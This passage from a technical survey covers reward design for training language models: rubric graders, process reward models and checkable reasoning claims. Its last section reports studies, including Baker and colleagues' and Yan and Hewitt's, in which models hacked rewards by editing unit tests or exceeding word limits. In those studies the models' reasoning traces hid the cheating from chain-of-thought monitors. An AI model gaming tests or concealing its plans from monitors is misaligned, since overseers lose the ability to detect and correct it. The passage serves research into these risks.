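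Yu and colleagues also check each criterion with the most reliable method available. In their image tasks, some criteria have exact answers, such as the time shown on a clock, and others need interpretation. For an exact criterion, a language model that isn't given the correct value extracts the value from the response, and a program compares the two. A grader marks the remaining criteria. Across 15 benchmarks, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than one trained only on final answers, depending on the training data.

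### Adding criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion carries half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest. When a policy was trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, it kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point is meant to keep the gain and avoid the decline.

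Their grader also compares responses instead of scoring them one by one. For each criterion, it compares every pair in a group of eight, and a response's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. That takes at least 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 for a 13-criterion rubric, while scoring each response separately would take 104 scores. The grader is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the method doesn't need a stronger model.

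The team tested both changes on Qwen3-4B. FictionBench measures how often GPT-5.2 prefers the trained model's stories to the original model's. The HealthBench column gives the trained model's improvement over the original.

| Criteria | Grader's task | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Score each response | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All at once | Compare pairs | 69.6% | Not reported |
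| One at a time | Score each response | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| One at a time | Compare pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparison produced most of the gain in fiction, while the gradual rubric produced most of it in medicine. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a grader can score a medical criterion consistently without a comparison, for instance whether the response lists a treatment's side effects, but needs a second story to judge whether a plot is clear. The order of the criteria seems not to matter much, since three random orders matched or beat the planned one on FictionBench. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, so the gain did not depend only on one language model's judgments.

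### Graders that reason before scoring

Unlike a conventional reward model, a generative reward model writes text, and many analyse the response before giving a verdict. Developers can fine-tune one on examples of good analyses, then use reinforcement learning to reward it when its verdict matches a known label. The labels make it possible to check the verdicts even if the task being graded has no answer key.

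To train their grader, Yu and colleagues had several leading models mark the same responses and used the median mark for each criterion as the label. The reward covered the grader's format, marks and extracted values, but not its written reasoning. The grader marked 95.0% of criteria correctly on a held-out test. Because it learned from other models' marks, it may repeat mistakes that those models share.

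Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, used human labels for a harder problem, finding false sentences in answers to search queries. One example is the answer that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. He wrote it in 1948, and the supporting document gives 1949 as the year of publication. A grader that only compares the answer with the document can easily miss the difference. Ma and colleagues therefore trained their grader to judge whether a sentence matches the document, then reason about whether it is true, and then give a verdict.

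The team measured success with the F1 score for false sentences, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the grader either misses errors or flags true sentences. A grader that gave only verdicts scored 0.319. Adding the comparison with the document raised the score to 0.324, adding the reasoning raised it to 0.338, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.345. The extra computation therefore produced a real but small improvement, and the best grader still missed many errors or raised many false alarms. It identified the worst of several answers 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped on false sentences only after the team added a bonus for catching errors. Nearly 87% of the answers in the data were correct, so rewarding accuracy alone did little to encourage finding mistakes.

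A rubric can improve a grader with less compute than longer reasoning takes. Gunjal and colleagues found that graders of every size agreed with physicians' preferences more often with a rubric, and that the smallest graders gained the most. It is also unclear whether a grader that reasons is safer to train against, since Huang and colleagues recommend a kind of answer matcher that writes out no reasoning.

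A more basic objection is that a grader may share the policy's blind spots. If both models learned the same false claim in pretraining, the grader will mark it as correct and training will reinforce it. This objection applies most directly to Motwani and colleagues, whose grader is the policy's own starting model. They reply that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. When the untrained model chose the best of several of its own stories, GPT-5.2 usually preferred the choice to a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. This is a good answer for fiction, where a reader can see the quality on the page, but a weaker one for facts. A model that never learned the right drug dose can't detect a wrong one by rereading the response. To grade factual claims like this, it needs outside information, such as a reference answer or a program's check.

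Evaluation needs a different grader too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed an answer on one of the physicians' criteria, a model from the same family as the training grader passed the answer on that criterion about a quarter of the time before the policy was trained and nearly half the time afterward.

### Rubrics and rankings on the same tasks

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked the same pool of practising lawyers to evaluate legal work both by scoring it against rubrics and by comparing outputs. The study used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality on 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a summary judgment brief. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

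The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubrics did. Their average rank correlation with that order was 0.91, versus 0.15 for rubrics, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The high correlation appears only when many comparisons are combined. Individual judgments were less reliable, with single comparisons scoring 67% on the study's win-rate measure and rubric scores 54%. Comparisons also took less than half the time, and language models used as graders showed the same pattern.

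This is strong evidence against those particular rubrics, which other lawyers had written for the tasks in advance, but weaker evidence against rubrics in general. The prompts that created the three levels may have changed qualities that the rubrics didn't cover. The study also tested rubrics only for evaluating answers, not for training. On training, Yang and colleagues cite work by Viswanathan and colleagues in which policies trained on checklists followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models.

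Developers can also combine rubrics with pairwise comparisons. The *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a grader compare two responses under a rubric, in both orders, and accepts a preference only if the results agree. It reports that this matches human preferences better than strong conventional reward models on four benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses similar comparisons in both orders to label pairs for DPO. These methods keep the rubric's explicit criteria and have the grader compare responses, which it does more reliably than scoring them individually. Like preference rankings, however, they don't provide an absolute score.

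### Missing criteria and scarce experts

A rubric rewards only what its author thought to include. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, whose rubric has a single criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that meets it gets full marks whether it adds a useful remark about the test or an irrelevant fact. The researchers derive an upper limit on how far the training update can be from the ideal one, and this limit grows with the total weight of the missing criteria.

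Their remedy is to write new criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into criteria. Eight such comparisons yield about eight new criteria per prompt. Adding these criteria improved results by up to 8% over training with the original human-written rubrics alone. The method can catch a fault that nobody predicted, but only if the language model identifies it as a fault.

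The experts best able to write criteria have little time to do it. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time for their 30 tasks at about $48,500, and a training set needs thousands of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that experts don't have to write the rubrics, since rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did as well as rubrics the physicians wrote. But someone still has to supply good reference answers, and in fields such as law, experts may disagree about which answers are good.

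*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) avoids new expert work by learning from ordinary preference data. It trains one model to write rubrics and another to score responses with them, and rewards both when the response that people preferred gets the higher score. Any errors in those preferences carry over into the rubrics.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from a small number of expert judgments. The model being trained rewrites users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question. Before training, the team checked that an automated grader's scores on these criteria agreed with expert labels it had held back.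 The final reward combined the scores with a measure of whether the search found the answer. Rewards differed within 44% of groups of rewrites, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, and the share of relevant results in the top three rose by up to 6%. However, the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well 100 expert judgments would work where no answer key exists.

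## Scoring the intermediate steps of a solution

A rubric splits a response into separate criteria, but the scores are usually combined into one number for the whole output, as with a check on the final answer. The longer the output, the harder it is to judge any one step from that number. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on competition problems from 2024, and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones. The credit assignment problem is to work out which steps in such a trace earned or lost the reward.

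Process rewards score each step of a solution separately. They can measure whether a step is correct or whether it helped the model reach the right answer, and these can differ. For example, a true but irrelevant remark is correct but doesn't help, while a false step doesn't harm the answer if the model corrects it soon afterward.

### Human labels for each step

The scores usually come from a trained network. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two main kinds. An outcome reward model reads a problem $q$ and a complete solution, and predicts the chance that the final answer is correct. A process reward model makes a prediction for every step $x_t$, given the problem and the steps before it:

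$$p_t=\mathrm{PRM}\big([q,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}],\,x_t\big)$$

An answer key supplies the labels for an outcome reward model. Labels for steps are harder to get, and the early projects paid people to write them.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. The researchers labelled the steps before the mark correct and the rest incorrect. After discarding ambiguous problems and the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, they had 9,856 step labels from 1,560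 solutions.

For each test problem, the policy wrote 96 solutions. The team selected one by majority vote on the final answer or by a vote weighted by a reward model. Raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Policy | Selected by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
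| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone gave nearly the same accuracy as imitating human solutions, but the solutions with correct answers contained many more faulty steps. One such solution includes the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the correct total of 12 face masks.

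The step labels made little difference. The process reward model was only slightly better than the outcome reward model, and the figures for faulty steps are too noisy to tell the two apart. The rates are 0.5% for the process model and 0.6% for the outcome model if both raters must find an error for it to count, and 6.5% and 8.3% if one rater is enough.

A likely reason is that the outcome reward model learned to check steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect this happens because recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally, and they warn that it may not hold outside mathematics. The outcome reward model also had the advantage of more labels, because an answer key can label 96 solutions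 per problem without human annotation.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more step labels in 2023. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 human judgments on steps in model-written solutions to competition problems from MATH, which are much harder than GSM8K's. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that the Lightman team's process-supervised model solved 78% of test problems, substantially more than an outcome-supervised one. Choosing which solutions to label, instead of labelling at random, made the labelling more efficient.

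The two projects' results don't conflict, because their problems differed in difficulty and their numbers of labels differed by a factor of about 80. Harder problems need longer solutions, so the final answer gives less information about any one step. A few thousand labels may also have been too few to show a benefit on GSM8K.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labelling is accurate but slow and expensive, especially where it needs experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how later projects automated it. In Math-Shepherd (2024), a model samples several continuations of the solution from the end of a given step, a checker compares each final answer with the answer key, and the share of correct answers becomes the step's label. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) applied this method for comparison, using 15 solutions per problem and eight continuations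 from each intermediate step.

Suppose a five-step solution reaches a wrong answer, and eight continuations from each of the first three steps give these results.

| Continue after | Successes out of 8 | Estimated success rate | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 | 75% | |
| Step 2 | 6 | 75% | 0 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 12.5% | -62.5 points |

Step 3 is the likely error, but eight samples leave each success rate very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97% for six successes, and from under 1% to 53% for one. Comparing the two counts directly gives a clearer answer. If step 3 had made no difference, a drop from six successes to one would happen by chance about 2% of the time. That is good evidence when checking a single step, but checking many thousands of steps this way still produces many false alarms. A drop from six successes to four would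 happen by chance about 30% of the time, so it is very weak evidence of an error. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many continuations.

Sampling more continuations doesn't remove the method's bias, because the estimate measures how often a particular model succeeds from that step, which is only loosely related to whether the step is correct. On a hard problem, a model might succeed 5% of the time from a correct step, and all eight continuations would then fail 66% of the time. A model that is good at correcting its own mistakes can recover from a wrong step, which gives that step a high score. A continuation can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the method counts it as a success.

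The number of continuations also grows quickly. Fifteen solutions of ten steps each, with eight continuations from every step but the last, require 1,080 continuations per problem. A developer who needs only the first error can avoid most of them by testing the middle step, then repeating the process in whichever half contains the error. For a 16-step solution, that takes four tests instead of 16. *MM-PRM* describes tree search, which arranges the continuations as branches of a tree, as the most effective way to produce such labels at scale.

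Some methods reward progress, the change in success rate that a step causes. In the example, step 2 would score 0 and step 3 would score -0.625. If one continuation in eight also succeeds after step 4, that step scores 0, whereas scoring it by its raw success rate would penalise it for an earlier error. The changes over a whole solution add up to the final result, 1 or 0, minus the success rate at the start. A policy therefore cannot raise its total reward by adding steps that leave its chances unchanged, as it could if each step earned its own success rate. Progress scores are noisier, however, because each combines the errors of two estimates. PPO's second network serves a similar purpose without the additional sampling.

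### Token scores from the final check alone

PRIME, a 2025 method whose name stands for process reinforcement through implicit rewards, needs neither human step labels nor continuations. It relies on the same log-ratio as DPO. A second language model $\pi_\phi$ acts as the scorer, and its score for an output $o$ is

$$r_\phi(x,o)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(o\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})}$$

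Developers train the scorer so that $\sigma(r_\phi)$ predicts whether the output will pass the final check. The score is a sum over tokens, so each term can serve as the reward for one token, and the terms within a step add up to a score for that step. If three steps contribute +0.9, +0.6 and -2.3, only step 3 lowers the score, bringing the total to -0.8 and the predicted chance of passing to 31%.

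Training fits only the sum of the step contributions to a label. Contributions of +0.9, -2.3 and +0.6 would fit this solution equally well, but would indicate that step 2 was the mistake instead. The individual contributions become informative only when many solutions share similar steps but end differently. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned to track step correctness from final answers, which gives some reason to expect that the contributions will become informative, at least on simple mathematics.

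The scorer can keep learning as the policy changes because the checker labels every new output. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, attributes lower development costs and less reward hacking to updating the scorer online without step labels.

### Ranking solutions and training the policy

The early successes of step scores came mostly from ranking, where the policy writes many solutions, the process reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Because the policy has not been trained to raise these scores, the reward model's errors are mostly accidental. Training the policy on the scores shifts it towards whatever the reward model overrates.

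Uesato and colleagues used reward models both to train the policy and to select answers at test time. For training with the process reward model, they generated 96 candidates for each step from the policy and kept the highest-scoring one before moving to the next step. They then fine-tuned the policy on the completed solutions and repeated the procedure. For the outcome reward model, they kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions. With reward-model selection at test time, the two trained policies had almost identical error rates, 12.9% for the process version and 12.7% for the outcome version. When each policy gave a single answer with no selection, the process version was worse, with 34.4% wrong answers against 31.2%. Training directly on final answers gave 35.0%.

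DeepSeek-AI also tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. And a learned process reward model is open to the same reward hacking, and needs the same retraining, that led the team to avoid learned rewards for final answers. The team found such models good at ranking solutions and guiding a search, but concluded that in large-scale training the benefit was small relative to the extra computation. It published no figures for these experiments, and it cautions that its failure doesn't show that the approach cannot work.

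The first two objections are stronger for reasoning models than they were for the short solutions of 2022. Uesato and colleagues' rule labels every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. If a model made such a mistake, wrote "wait" and started again, the rule would penalise the recovery, which is the behaviour that made R1-Zero better at mathematics.

Automatic labeling takes a lot of compute for traces this long. If a trace of 8,793 tokens has a step every 100 tokens, it has about 88 steps. Sampling eight continuations from each step, each half as long as the trace on average, generates roughly 3 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the trace itself. A developer would do this only for the reward model's training data, but would have to repeat it whenever the policy changed enough to make the labels out of date.

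### Using step scores when every answer fails

Since 2025, researchers have looked for narrower uses of step scores while still relying mainly on the final check. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only on problems where every sampled output fails, since the reward gives GRPO no training signal there. Such problems are common. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got no reward on 45.6% of its MATH training problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

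When a group contains both correct and incorrect outputs, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. When all of them fail, a process reward model scores the steps. Each step $j$ of output $i$ then gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and the method compares this sum with the sums for every step in the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}$$

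Here $S_i$ is the number of steps in the output. Consider two failed solutions whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 for the first solution and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 for the second. The resulting advantages are +1.70, +0.27, -1.01 and +0.74, -0.69, -1.01. Both opening steps score 0.9, but the first solution's opening step has a larger advantage because a better step follows it. Tokens in different steps of the same output can therefore get different multipliers, so the policy can learn from the sound opening of a failed attempt.

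The alternative, combining the step scores into one reward for the whole solution, works badly. If the scores are multiplied, for example, twenty good steps at 0.95 each give a reward of only 0.36, and one mistaken low score can ruin the reward for an otherwise sound solution. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
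| Final check, GRPO | 24.8 | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Final check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | 71.8 | 44.4 |
| Product of step scores | 10.0 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Product of step scores, only when all outputs fail | 26.7 | 71.0 | 39.6 |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 21.7 | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 72.1 | 41.6 |

The restriction to failed groups accounts for most of the difference. With it, the product of step scores went from the worst reward in the table to slightly better than plain GRPO, and removing it from VeriGate lowered performance by about 6 points. The finer credit assignment added roughly 1 point.

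Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters, but the absolute gains over GRPO were 3.0 and 1.6 points. The larger model's biggest relative gain, 50% on AIME, corresponds to solving three of 30 problems instead of two. Dr. GRPO, which needs no step scores, scored within about a point of VeriGate on the smaller model.

Their evidence on reward hacking is stronger. They trained policies on hard problems using one process reward model, then scored the outputs with Math-Shepherd's as well. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the training reward model and 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies solved under 2% of the problems, so the first policy's much higher training score did not come from solving more problems correctly.

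VeriGate reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. VeriGate proves that the advantages stay the same if a habit of the policy shifts or rescales all the sums $c_{i,j}$ for a problem equally. But the proof doesn't cover a phrase that raised every step's score by 0.1, because this would raise the sums more for steps with more steps after them. When step scores are positive, the sum also favours longer solutions. A solution with ten steps scored 0.5 has a sum of 5.0 at its first step, while one with four steps scored 0.9 has a sum of 3.6.

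The method also depends on the process reward model where that model is least reliable, because groups in which every output fails come mostly from hard problems. The model's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions on a harder set got low scores.

### Checking the claims in a trace

Some steps contain claims that a program can check without a learned reward model. Kim and colleagues, whose chess experiments showed analysis getting worse as move choice improved, call their remedy verifiable process supervision. Their traces follow a fixed format that states, for each candidate move, whether it captures a piece or gives check, how far ahead the player would be, the chance of winning and the likely continuation. A parser extracts these claims, and a program checks them against the rules of chess or the analysis of the chess engine Stockfish. Yes-or-no claims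 are scored as right or wrong, while a number gets full credit if it is within a tolerance of the engine's value and less credit the further away it is.

The reward adds the claims to the usual terms:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{format}}+R_{\mathrm{answer}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the score for one type of claim, $w_k$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts relative to the answer. The weights change during training to favour the types of claim on which the model scores worst. If $\mu_k$ is the running average score for claim type $k$, its weight is proportional to $e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$, subject to a minimum. With $T=0.5$ and average scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the two types of claim would get 27% and 73% of the weight. Compared with keeping the weights fixed, changing them reduced the error in estimated winning chances from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points for a model that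 had first trained on a million positions. The benefit was modest for models that started with less knowledge of chess.

The effect was largest in a Llama model distilled from R1. After training that rewarded only the answer, it chose the move it had rated highest in 31.2% of positions, down from 97.8%. When training also rewarded the claims, it did so in 98.5%. Both versions found the best move almost equally often (54.1% and 54.5%).

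The method worked on GSM8K too, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Correct final answers | Correct arithmetic claims | Final answer matches the trace's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then answer reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then answer and claim rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

In these results, arithmetic improved slightly with the answer reward and only consistency fell, although the paper's abstract says the reward degraded both. The claim rewards made the reasoning much more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers.

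This reward scores the steps but does not solve the credit assignment problem. It combines the claim scores into one total for the whole output, so a false claim in an otherwise good trace gets the same update as the true claims around it. The checks also cover only what the format makes explicit, so a trace can pass them by stating ten true facts about a position and still miss the one that decides the game.

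### When the extra cost pays

Step scores have so far added little accuracy where a reliable final check exists and the policy sometimes passes it. Uesato et al. and Kim et al. found about the same final accuracy with and without them, and VeriGate's gains were a few points on small models. A learned process reward model also needs labels and adds computation during training. A developer who cares only about final answers should probably try simpler measures first, such as choosing problems that the policy solves some of the time.

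The case for scoring intermediate steps is stronger when people will use the steps. A tutoring system that reaches the right answer through nonsensical steps is useless to a student, and an auditor needs reasoning that matches the conclusion. If a program can check the important claims, Kim and colleagues' method provides such reasoning without a learned judge. The main added work is writing the format and fine-tuning the model to use it.

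Ranking is another good use, because a developer can train the reward model once and never optimise the policy against it. The developer can also use the scores to decide when to withhold an answer. When Uesato and colleagues let their fine-tuned model skip the 30% of problems where its selected solution scored lowest, the share of attempted problems it got wrong fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Uesato and colleagues recommend step feedback most strongly where no complete and reliable measure of the result exists. Mathematics is a poor guide to its value there, because a false step usually spoils the final answer and an outcome reward therefore discourages it indirectly. In a customer-service system, manipulating users might raise their satisfaction ratings, so an outcome reward could encourage a bad step. Judging individual actions avoids this only if the judge can recognise a bad one. A program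 can measure the power consumption and area of a finished chip design, but judging each placement decision takes detailed expert knowledge. (Whether to grade a model's reasoning for its intentions is a separate matter, with risks of its own.)

*FindTheFlaws* raises the question of whether step supervision learned on mathematics carries over to medicine, law or biology, where errors are less clear-cut and arguments don't always proceed in steps. It provides expert-annotated errors for testing this. Until such tests show good transfer, developers in these fields should expect to pay experts to label steps.

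## Whether the reward should depend on what the reasoning says

A judge that reads a trace for mistakes could also read it for harmful content, tone or signs of bad intent, and lower the reward if it finds any. A developer may have good reasons to do this. A model asked for help with a dangerous chemical may write out part of the method before refusing, which is a problem if the company shows traces to users. Traces that ramble or mix languages are hard to follow. A trace can also reveal a bad plan that the response conceals, and a grader that reads only the response would reward that plan. DeepSeek-AI's safety reward for R1 took the trace into account.

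The main objection to basing the reward on what the reasoning says is that a model can earn it either by giving up a bad plan or by carrying out the plan without mentioning it. If training teaches the model to leave bad plans out of its reasoning, the many developers who use another language model to monitor traces for misbehaviour lose a useful safety tool. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A developer therefore has to decide separately whether to read the traces and whether to reward what they contain.

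### Rewarding innocent-looking traces

The best-known experiment on this is OpenAI's, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first had GPT-4o monitor a more advanced model's reasoning traces without making the reward depend on them. The model was being trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the reward depended on passing unit tests. It had found two ways to pass without doing the work, and both had spread to nearly every training environment. A monitor that read only the model's actions and final outputs caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the traces caught 95%, because the model often stated its plan outright.

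Next they added a monitor to the reward. They trained a less advanced reasoning model on similar tasks and let it edit the tests, although they instructed it not to in the prompt. A program detected cheating by undoing any changes to the tests and rerunning them. The model only had to pass the tests in the baseline run, but in the other run it also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace.

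The model trained with the monitor wrote more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now detected almost none of it. In one typical trace, the model considered several reasonable fixes and planned to check certain functions, but then edited a test to make it pass.

Selection alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a model's outputs on a hard task start out as in the first column below, and training keeps only those that earn the reward.

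| Type of output | At the start | Kept by the tests alone | Kept by the tests and the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 8% | 20% | 80% |
| Cheats and admits it in the trace | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Fails the tests | 60% | 0% | 0% |

At the start, the monitor catches 30 of every 32 cheating outputs, or 94%. Adding the monitor to the reward cuts cheating from 80% of the outputs kept to 20%, but the monitor catches none of the cheating that remains. Reinforcement learning may not preserve this four-to-one ratio of genuine solutions to hidden cheating, because both earn the full reward. Hidden cheating can become more common than genuine solutions if it is easier to learn.

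The result also depends on when training stops. For a fairer comparison, Baker and colleagues let each model write up to 32 outputs per task and took the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the model with the monitor in its reward produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed low. A developer would need an independent measure of cheating to know when to stop, and most real environments don't have one.

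The experiment made cheating easier to hide because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions, and editing a test takes so little planning that the model didn't need to write the plan down. Complex exploits may be much harder to carry out without visible reasoning. Even so, Baker and colleagues recommend keeping strong optimisation pressure off the trace and accepting what they call a monitorability tax, which might be a slightly weaker model or more expensive inference. Some concerns that motivate grading traces can be addressed without grading them. A company that worries about harmful text, for example, can show users a summary written by a separate model.

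### When the reward sees only the response

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully protect the trace from the reward's influence. The same weights produce the trace and the response, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other, an effect researchers call spillover. If a model learns never to state certain things in its responses, it may also stop stating them in its traces.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that training on responses has already affected the reasoning of commercial models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, he guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between the reasoning trace and the response, so training on responses in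 effect trains the traces too. He has no access to the training runs that could settle the question.

A faulty reward on the response can also make the trace misleading, even if no judge reads the trace. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tested this on three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Each model was trained twice on the same prompts, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a reward for something else. A monitor then read the traces and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

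The monitor's score in the table runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of hacks the monitor caught, adjusted for hacks that would have happened anyway, multiplied by the average rate at which it correctly did not flag other outputs. The ranges cover the three models.

| Instruction | What earned the faulty reward | Outputs that hacked the reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
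| Score two responses that people liked equally | Favouring the one written by Gemini | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests but failing others | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

With the correct reward, the models hacked at most 15% of the time on programming and never on the other tasks. With the faulty reward, the monitor flagged only 18% of hacks on average. In the word-limit task, the models reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote responses up to three times that length.

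This can happen because the update that reinforces an overlong response also reinforces the part of the trace about keeping it short. A trace that stated the real aim would get no higher reward, so training doesn't favour it. The tasks are extreme, since two of the rewards directly contradict the prompt, and a model can write too many words without planning to. But the experiment shows that a trace can become uninformative without any reward for hiding things.

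Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found the same result when the conflict was less direct. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a checker that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The model learned to write plausible working and then give a negative answer, and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy also fell when they trained a model to translate theorems into Lean and rewarded any statement that compiled, including trivial ones. Adding the monitor to the reward made the traces worse in both settings. In a third setting, where the model could write code that passed only the visible tests, adding the monitor to the reward at first reduced cheating, but the model resumed cheating once its traces could fool the monitor.

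Results from large training runs are more reassuring. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not meaningfully reduce monitorability on average. On some tasks that needed little reasoning, however, the traces got shorter during training and monitorability fell. The small experiments were designed to make a model depart from its prompt, while most rewards in a production run presumably encourage following it. Both results can therefore be right, and a developer's risk depends on how many environments have an exploitable reward.

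### Rewards for length and language

A reward can depend on the form of a reasoning trace without depending on its content. Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers often add a penalty for length. This penalty encourages the model to leave things out, though it doesn't directly encourage deception.

Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of a length penalty by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on difficult science questions. They applied the penalty in a way that protected correct answers. The median trace shrank from 886 tokens to 256, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 45% before and 46% after. A language model then rated how easily a person could follow each trace and how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contained. Readability hardly changed, but the completeness rating fell from 0.89 to 0.74, and their combined measure of monitorability fell from 0.92 to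 0.80.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the penalty did no harm. But the study measured completeness on science questions, not how often a monitor missed misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how much the shorter traces reduced safety. OpenAI's evaluations similarly found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable. They also suggest another form of the monitorability tax. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation.

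DeepSeek-AI's language reward for R1 made traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The reward only counts words in the target language, so an output that hides a plan gets no more reward than one that states it in that language. The reward may even help a monitor because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a trace in French is useless to a monitor that understands only English, however complete the trace is.

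A step reward that penalises suspicious statements gives a model a direct reason to conceal its intentions, because it can avoid the penalty by leaving those statements out. A step reward that checks whether an arithmetic claim is true gives it little reason to do so, although the model could still avoid making claims that might fail the check.

### Training on policy reasoning before reinforcement learning

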